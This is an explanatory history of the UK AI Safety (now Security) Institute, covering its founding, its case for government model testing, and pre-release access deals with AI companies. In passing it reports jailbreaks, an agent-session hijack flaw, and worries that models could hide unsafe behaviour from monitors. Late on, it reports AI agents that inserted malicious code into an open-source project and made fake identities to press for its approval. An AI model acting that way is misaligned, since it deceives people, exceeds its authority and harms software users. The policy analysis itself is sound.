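# Henry de Zoete and the founding of the UK AI Safety Institute

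## How the Taskforce became the Institute in 2023

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It began as a team that ministers announced in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Henry de Zoete, its Director since August 2026, was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI adviser when the government founded it.

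De Zoete came to the subject from politics and business. From 2010 to 2013 he was a special adviser, a political appointee who works for a minister, to Michael Gove at the Department for Education. He later became digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). In 2014 he and a university friend, Will Hodson, started The Big Deal, a company that negotiated with energy suppliers for its customers. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which interviewed both founders, their better-known company, Look After My Bills, grew out of a flaw in The Big Deal, whose customers often went back to worse tariffs when a deal ran out. Look After My Bills, founded in 2018, switched customers automatically, and GoCo Group bought it in 2019. De Zoete was a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office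 board from 2020 to 2024. He also advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street from 2023 until July 2024, in a civil service post that, unlike his education job, was not party-political.

Frontier AI, the Institute's main subject, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 these included GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls the term contested and extends the Institute's scope to narrow systems, built for a single task, where the potential for harm is high.

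Such models are hard to govern because their makers cannot predict what a new one will be able to do. Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to organise the government's AI summit, made this point to MPs, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records. He told them that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had ten to a hundred times that investment. Someone therefore has to examine each model once it exists. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, or try to break its safeguards. The department's definition excluded any pass mark because the purpose was to understand the system.

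### From adoption to safety testing

The Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was set up to build national AI capability and encourage broad adoption across the economy, rather than as a safety body. (Foundation models are AI systems that learn from huge volumes of data and can then be used for many different tasks.) Sunak and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an initial £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April 2023. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Donelan promised to put safety and reliability first, but mainly because they would give businesses and the public the confidence to use the technology.

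Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the unit that had run Britain's COVID-19 vaccine effort. They wanted it to move as quickly, so they gave it an expert chair who answered directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and had delegated authority to make fast decisions. But the Taskforce was still functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The department's most senior official was accountable for the Taskforce's spending, the usual Treasury controls applied, and ministers answered to Parliament for it.

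On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) describes a discussion of safe and responsible development, and West's *Prime Minister joins Industry Chiefs to roadmap future of AI regulation* (2023) reports that the three executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives further details from two people with knowledge of the meeting. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised the executives by turning to the risks of AI, and asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree that his government could test their latest models before release, though the details of that access remained to be settled.

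Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had been "surprising even to them". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which quotes him, traces the Institute's origin to this meeting. That slightly oversimplifies the history, since the Taskforce already had a name and a budget. But the April announcement contained nothing about access to companies' unreleased models, and by June ministers were advertising that access. The meeting seems to be when testing became central to the plan.

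The government named Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. As an investor in AI, he was an awkward choice to lead a body that would examine the field. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* records that he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. His first priority was safety research in time for an international summit that autumn.

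When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one researcher in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April. Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total passed 50 in early September, after 11 weeks, and reached 150 by the end of October. This is an odd measure, because ten people with five years each score the same as five people with ten, and a team could score highly without having tested anything. It does show how little experience the team had at the start.

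The first of those figures came out on 7 September, the day the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told MPs and peers, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. But in the same statement they still expected the Taskforce to strengthen British AI capability and deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector.

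National security officials were the largest group on the seven-member advisory board that Hogarth announced with the new name. The three were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two members were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI working on how to make language models do what people intend. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, added experience of front-line public services, and Clifford became vice-chair to link the Taskforce to the summit.

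In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), dated 30 October, Hogarth wrote that the hardest challenge so far was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because it could not match what companies paid. Yarin Gal of Oxford had become research director while keeping his university post, and David Krueger of Cambridge had helped to plan the research. Jade Leung now joined from OpenAI, where she had worked on governance, and Rumman Chowdhury from Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that by February 2024 Krueger was returning to academic work and Chowdhury was no longer a research director. The researchers' combined experience had risen only to 168 years.

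Outside organisations filled some of the gaps, and by the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and act on their own. The security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks, the Collective Intelligence Project on social effects, and Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour and the loss of human control. The others were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, OpenMined, RAND and Redwood Research.

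Sunak announced on 26 October that he would continue the Taskforce's work over the longer term through an AI Safety Institute. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and the Taskforce's researchers gave demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of control and unpredictable progress. The government launched the Institute the next day, as the summit closed. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to prepare processes and systems for testing the powerful models expected in 2024 before their release.

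### What the launch changed

The new body was meant to last. DSIT promised to fund it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, if it could show a continuing need for the money. But its permanence rested on that promise and a policy paper, not on an Act of Parliament. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, so ministers could reshape it without passing a law.

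The Institute had a narrower remit than the Taskforce. It took on safety research and evaluations, while DSIT's policy teams kept the search for new public-sector uses of AI and the effort to strengthen national capability, as Markson (2023) noted in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. This divided the April plan and left the policy teams with the part that ministers had stressed most at the start.

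Within the narrower remit, DSIT gave it three functions:

- **Evaluations.** Early tests would cover help for people seeking to cause harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might lead to a loss of human control.
- **Research.** One problem on the list was that testers can underestimate a system, so that a reassuring result reflects a weak test. Another was how to build safer systems where companies and universities were doing too little work.
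- **Exchange of information.** The Institute would set up voluntary channels between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other, and officials hoped that it could act as a trusted go-between.

Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board moved to the Institute with him, and the Taskforce's researchers formed the core of the Institute's staff. DSIT remained the parent department and planned to recruit a chief executive.

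The Institute also gained no power over the companies whose models it would test. DSIT stated that the Institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. A developer could therefore release a model regardless of the Institute's findings. This followed from the government's wider policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, recounts that the UK set up an institute to monitor the risks but, unlike the European Union, held back from regulating how companies develop frontier AI. Calling the Institute permanent in November 2023 showed that the government meant to keep testing models, but left open whether anyone had to act on the results.

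### Who did what

Several people can claim credit for the Institute. Hogarth credited Sunak and Donelan with the decision itself, saying they chose to "double down" on the bet they had made with the Taskforce. That seems right, since only ministers could commit the money, but it leaves open who shaped the proposal and who built the organisation.

There is good evidence about who built the Institute. Hogarth led the Taskforce in public and recruited for it, and he recalled that he and Rajkumar, by then an adviser to Donelan, were doing the first hiring in July 2023. Rajkumar's part was large enough that UKTN reported his departure under the headline *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. He described his time in government as "two years spent creating" the Institute, the summit and a national computing resource for AI research. Hogarth and Clifford both backed this account,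 which would be weak evidence alone because he was a departing official summarising his own work. Hogarth had also praised Rajkumar's influence in print as early as September 2023.

Oliver Ilott, the Taskforce's director, ran the civil service side. He came from Sunak's private office, where he had led the domestic team, and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth compared his energy to that of General Groves, the army officer who managed the American atomic bomb project.

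Clifford's role is easier to overstate. He advised ministers on the Taskforce from April, while they looked for a chair. In August the government chose him and the former diplomat Jonathan Black to lead preparations for the summit (Reuters, *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit*, 2023). UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) calls him a key figure in both the summit and the launch of the Institute. But Clifford told MPs on 8 November 2023 that he had been "just" the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, and that he would finish that Friday.

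The broadest claims are about de Zoete. According to *Henry de Zoete*, a profile by the Oxford Martin School, the research school where he became a visiting fellow, he led the UK's approach to AI, including the summit and the setting up of the Institute. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* makes nearly the same claim, with "strategy" in place of "approach". The wording is so similar that the profiles may well share a source, and people often supply or approve the text of such pages themselves, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

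Outside accounts give him a smaller and vaguer part. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) credits him with "a key role" in the Institute's establishment, without saying what he did. Trendall confirms only that he was Sunak's top AI adviser. Hogarth thanked many colleagues by name in his three progress reports, but not de Zoete. TIME's reconstruction of the founding doesn't name him either, although it mentions a small, unnamed team in Downing Street that was trying to work out what the companies had agreed to.

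This omission is weak evidence against him, because advisers to a prime minister do much of their work in private, and a chair writing about recruitment had more reason to thank the recruits. De Zoete left few public statements from that year. Neither profile gives the month he started, so it is unclear whether he was in post for the April announcement or the May meeting. The claim that he led the policy from inside Downing Street fits his job, but the evidence that names individuals points to Hogarth, Rajkumar and Ilott for the hiring and day-to-day building of the organisation.

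## The case for testing AI models inside government

The case for government testing set out here comes from documents of the government de Zoete advised, above all DSIT's November 2023 policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, because he made no known public statement of it while in Downing Street. When MPs took evidence on the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the witnesses in the UK Parliament transcript were Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant. De Zoete was also Britain's co-lead negotiator for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School, but many governments negotiated the text, and it does not show who argued for what. He signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* later, in November 2026, when he was a Director.

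Ministers argued, roughly, that companies had a commercial interest in the results of their own safety tests and that nobody outside could check those results. They also argued that each company tested in its own way, and that some of the most important tests needed secrets that only a state holds. In their view, a government that couldn't measure what the models did could neither regulate them sensibly nor anticipate the next jump in their capabilities, so it needed its own testers. Most of this argument holds up, but in a narrower form than ministers gave it.

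### Independent judges

In a UK government press release at the end of the summit, Sunak said of the AI companies, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework." He added that until then only the companies had tested new models for safety, which was an overstatement given the earlier tests by ARC Evals. DSIT was more careful, acknowledging in its paper that a few private organisations evaluated the most advanced models. But it said most of the work took place inside the leading companies, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results.

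The worry doesn't depend on companies being dishonest. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME in 2024 that even labs that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". Commercial incentives also affect which tests get done. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on interviews with dozens of people in the field, found that large companies favour tests of performance and of safety problems that could damage their reputation. Problems that matter more to society may get less attention. (The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body that studies data and AI.)

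But governments have interests too. TIME pointed out in January 2025 that British ministers hoped AI companies would help a struggling economy, and so had reason not to antagonise them. Irving said that the Institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, which was hard to avoid under a voluntary system. A charity or a private auditor can also be independent of the companies.

The second point is fairly easy to answer, because DSIT wanted the Institute to support private testers, not replace them. The first is harder. The best reply is that a ministry's conflict of interest differs from a company's, since civil servants earn nothing from a model's release and answer to Parliament through ministers. Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, went further and told TIME that only governments could legitimately make the pivotal decisions about AI. Even without that claim,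 having both government and companies judge a model is better than relying on either alone, because their biases differ.

DSIT's complaint about the lack of a common standard is easier to accept, because two companies can each announce that a model did well after asking it quite different questions. According to the UK government (2023), governments at the summit planned to work towards shared testing methods and, eventually, shared standards.

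But a standard can be set too early. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's Andrew Strait described a new field without robust standards or practices. A developer can also game a known test by training the model on the questions or picking the tests that suit it. Publishing a standard set of questions could make this easier.

The Institute has made more progress on shared tools than on shared standards. It released Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. The Institute also tries to write down its methods and draft its report before it receives a model. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder for testers to choose a convenient measure once they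 have seen the results. Both steps make it easier for outsiders to see how a tester reached a conclusion, though neither makes one company's figures comparable with another's.

### What only a state knows

DSIT wrote that only governments could run evaluations on national security, because these needed "access to very sensitive knowledge". A literal reading of this fits badly with the Institute's later work, in which testers kept classified information out of the models, which ran on the companies' computers. Irving told TIME that testers can work around this restriction by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If a model gives detailed advice on experiments with the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one.

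Secret information helps testers choose a harmless task that is a good stand-in for the real threat, then judge whether the model's answer would have removed an obstacle that actually holds attackers back. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that mapping the routes from a model's capability to a real attack often takes highly sensitive information about methods and attackers. Without that information, outside testers such as university biologists could ask about the same harmless virus and run the experiment well, but still not know which results should alarm them. This is a smaller advantage than DSIT claimed, but it is enough to justify having some testers with security clearance.

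### Measuring before regulating

DSIT said the Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said there was "no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted him in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report and replied that this could not be true if society was to get through such fast change.

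Governments regulate some products without testing them. Drug companies, for example, run their own clinical trials to standards that regulators set, and the regulators judge the evidence. Under that model, the state needs people who can interpret test results, but not necessarily its own laboratory. The argument for testing AI models inside government is that nobody in 2023 knew what a good standard for a frontier model would look like, and officials were unlikely to learn this from company reports they couldn't check.

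"Measure first" has no natural end, however, because a government can always learn more before it legislates. DSIT said in 2023 that a better understanding of the risks would inform its regulatory framework. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

The Institute has tried to link test results to action through capability thresholds. A threshold is an ability that testers can define in advance, such as one that removes a barrier for attackers, and that should trigger a particular response when a model reaches it. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments had a significant role in setting such thresholds. But a threshold only helps if tests can show whether a model has reached it.

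### What a clean result is worth

The government never promised that tests could prove a model safe. DSIT warned in its paper that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards worked, and described evaluations as an early warning system. The AI Security Institute has since written that the science is too young for its tests to certify that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that tests can identify dangers, but that the science is not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

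An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and that testers make 500 attempts. The chance that they see nothing wrong is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If they had put the chance of this flaw at 50% beforehand, a clean result should lower their estimate only to about 38%, whereas a single dangerous answer would prove that the flaw existed. After release, a million similar attempts by users would produce dangerous help about 1,000 times.

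With about 3,000 attempts, the testers would have a 95% chance of catching the flaw, but more attempts don't help if they are trying the wrong thing. What a model can do depends on how the user words the request, what extra training the model has had, and what software surrounds it. The Institute's testers vary all of these, but admit that they are a long way from matching what a determined attacker could get out of a model. In 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that its results also depend on how much computing power an AI agent may use. Standard tests cap this amount, and raising the cap changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, so a low score may be a result of the cap.

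There is also little time for testing. The Institute was piloting a tiered system that starts with quick automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Concerning or surprising results lead to further work by experts, which can take several weeks. This is a sensible way to ration scarce staff, but a danger that the quick tests miss may never be examined more closely. The AI Security Institute lists this as an open scientific question.

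Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Testers may overestimate its ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they use for scoring, so the Institute uses separate tasks for each. A correct answer to a worrying question also matters less if a search engine gives the same answer. To check this, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools.

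The Ada Lovelace Institute raised two further problems in 2024. The first is that small changes to a product can override a model's safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version the public later uses. The AI Safety Institute's testers seem to agree, since they want to test again after significant updates. The second problem is that a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of different products, whereas regulators know roughly how patients will take a drug. This objection is strongest for harms such as bad advice or discrimination, which depend heavily on who uses a product and for what. It is weaker for help with building a weapon, where most of the danger comes from the model's ability itself.

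In December 2026 the Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solved difficult problems without visible reasoning.

### Testing without the power to stop a release

The Ada Lovelace Institute complained mainly that the AI Safety Institute could neither compel access to a model nor block its release. It argued that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute", and wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute and other regulators both powers, along with access to training data. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to work with sector regulators on testing AI products where people use them. It warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

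"Only meaningful" goes too far, because voluntary tests can also lead companies to repair their safeguards. According to The Star, the Institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They pass their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But TIME found that, as of January 2025, the Institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders therefore had to take the repairs largely on trust, which is close to the problem DSIT had set out to solve.

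If tests cannot show that a model is safe, as the critique suggests, a regulator that must approve each model has little to base its approval on. Medicines regulators can ask for proof of safety because clinical trials can supply reasonably good proof. A narrower power to stop or delay a release when testers find a specific, serious danger would fit the evidence better, because evaluations are good at finding such dangers. It would still require an agreed threshold between tolerable and intolerable dangers.

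By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute rated the testing itself much more highly. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's new report. The group called the government institute's technical capacity world-class, but objected that its work had no connection to enforcement and proposed a dedicated regulator that could set conditions for release. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly praised the government institute's work as invaluable, but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee any action when the government and a company assessed a model's safety differently.

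Ministers have not accepted this. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd was asked whether the Institute would gain binding regulatory functions. She replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in 2024 that Britain could make access to models a condition of selling to a market of nearly 70 million people, preferably in step with the United States and the European Union. The two sides disagree about how much companies value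 British customers, which better evaluations won't settle.

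## Access to models before release, and joint testing with the United States

On 12 June 2023, about three weeks after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". "Early" suggests that officials would see a model before the public did, but a company could also give them "priority" access to a model it had already released. Sunak didn't say which models testers would get or how long they would have. The commitment was voluntary, so the government had no legal recourse if a company interpreted it narrowly.

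### What the companies would hand over

According to TIME, officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. They began by asking for the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own computers and study its internal workings without the developer's help. This would have let the Taskforce's testers use classified information on secure government machines, without any company being able to watch.

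The companies refused outright to hand over their models' weights. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. They also feared that if one government got the weights, others would ask for them, including undemocratic ones. The second reason is harder to answer, because Britain could have offered good security but could not control what other governments demanded.

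Officials dropped the request once it became clear that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that they should never have made it. According to TIME, they had learned that the companies held the power, and decided that staying on good terms with them mattered more than pressing them. That account seems fair, but dropping the request also limited what the Institute could test. Irving told TIME that, with the access the Institute then had, some of the experiments that would give more confidence in a model could only be done inside the companies. The Institute lacked the expertise and equipment to study weights anyway. Irving said it would ask for them again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

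Because the tests ran on the companies' own computers, some researchers worried that a company might watch them and adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Since the companies ran the servers, the government presumably had to trust them not to keep logs.

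### The Bletchley statement

More companies took part in the Bletchley summit, but their commitments went little further. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session on 2 November, participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, both before and after release. They also planned to share results with countries where a model would be used, when they could do so safely. Developers remained responsible for devising and running their own safety tests. No company committed to giving any government a model by a set date.

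The governments' new role covered models "developed within their countries", and they would work with other governments "as appropriate". Since most frontier models come from American companies, this wording gave the US government priority.

Accounts differ on how many companies took part. The statement lists ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so nine is the fairer count, and accounts that give eight leave out xAI. Ten countries and the European Union also joined. China did not join, although it had signed the summit's general declaration.

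Sunak described a firmer arrangement in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The Ada Lovelace Institute later gave a third version, in which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to provide their latest models ahead of release. The companies and the government never published detailed terms that would show which version was right.

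### Whether the companies kept their word

In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the Institute access to a model before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without a British test, and OpenAI and Meta had not shared their upcoming models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

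Hogarth was more positive in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, where he described "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing. The only completed test he mentioned, which the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, was of an unnamed frontier model that may well have been Google's Gemini Ultra. Engagement can mean talks as well as tests, so Hogarth's account doesn't really contradict Politico's.

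The Institute could always test models that were already public. It did so in April 2024 and found that even basic "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) worked on the models it tested.

### The agreement with the United States

Clegg's remark shows why Britain needed the Americans. Sunak and the US Vice President, Kamala Harris, had launched their countries' institutes together, and in April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the institutes. According to the AI Security Institute, it covered safety testing, standards and research, on which the two bodies would "work interoperably". This meant roughly that each should be able to use the other's methods and results.

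The British institute had around ten times the budget of the American one, by TIME's estimate, but the US government had jurisdiction over most of the developers. In August 2024 the US institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. In October the Biden administration directed it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. TIME wrote that the Americans might be better placed to secure access alone, "should it come to that".

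By November 2024 the British institute had tested 16 models (Hersey, 2024). TIME identified three that the institute had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For all three, the testers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The institute's wider set of tests also measured how well models could carry out sequences of actions on their own and whether they could manipulate people.

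The Gemini Ultra test found no significant risks that were not already known, according to two people who spoke to TIME. Nobody had reported the test before, so outsiders could not judge how thorough it was.

The British and American institutes ran the Claude test jointly and found the model better than any other they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards. They tested o1 jointly as well.

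### New names and deeper access

Ministers renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on crime and national security, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing and voluntary agreements, and asked it to guard against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

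The joint work continued after both changes, and the access improved. The AI Security Institute credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British testers tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. They had versions of the models that would not refuse requests, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitored for misuse. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to fix its products and retrain its filters.

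CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day. These cases are better evidence for voluntary testing than a list of models examined, because they link flaws to fixes, although the companies chose to publicise them.

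It is much harder to find out what the companies have withheld. After Google DeepMind gave the Institute early access to Gemini 3, the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in January that, for commercial and security reasons, the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Without a record of refusals, the public can't work out how often companies keep their promise.

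### Washington steps in

The Institute still had access to some of the most capable models in 2026. In April it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This was the first model to complete the Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, though ten are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The Institute concluded that the model could exploit poorly defended systems, and advised organisations to maintain basic protections such as security updates and access controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

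On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners without giving it to the Institute first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the Institute before launch. Politico's account of Claude 3 suggests there was an earlier case, unless the Financial Times meant only the period since regular testing began. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn. The government avoided criticising Anthropic, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the Institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

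A likely explanation emerged on 24 September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". This policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US reviewers had already tested it. De Zoete, by then the Institute's Director, acknowledged that the Institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

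The administration reversed its position within weeks. American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan confirmed that testing would continue and said that Britain had worked closely with the US to preserve it. He was "very confident" of access to the latest models, but would not call the arrangement permanent. He said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about that reliance, as quoted in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

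Google, Microsoft and xAI have meanwhile agreed to pre-release checks by the US government, adding to the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. But the administration has not published the security framework behind its policy, and groups on both the left and right have asked it to, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

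### Goodwill or legal powers

Critics saw the events of September as proof that access based on goodwill can end suddenly. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. In a post quoted by The Next Web, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relied on the AI institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider the Institute highly effective, also wrote in November that its way of working had been under threat.

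Defenders of the cooperative approach can point out that it secured access that no British law provided. TIME described Britain as the first country to reach such an agreement with the frontier companies. A law written in 2023 might also have demanded the wrong thing, because officials first asked for model weights that they did not need and could not have studied. By 2025 the companies were volunteering unreleased tools and versions of their models without safeguards, which a legal duty to "provide access" might not have produced.

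Critics also say that the Institute's dependence on AI companies makes it reluctant to offend them. The retreat over weights and the refusal to say which companies have cooperated support this. But in August 2026 the Institute publicly named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after finding 19 instances of "unsanctioned action" during its own cyber tests. In the worst case, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press for its approval. The Institute knew of no real-world harm but called it a serious security incident, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Institute may have felt obliged to disclose a failure in its own tests, but it could have left out the names, so the charge of timidity looks weaker than the charge of dependence.

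A British law would probably have helped less in September than Newton-Rex implied. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so Britain could not have threatened to keep the model out of the British market. If a British statute had conflicted with a request from the White House, an American company would probably have followed the White House. Legal powers would be more useful in ordinary cases, when a developer wants British customers and Washington does not object to the test.

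Ministers have promised such powers before. Before the 2024 election, Labour pledged "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and that November officials still expected legislation to underpin the Institute's work. Two years later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

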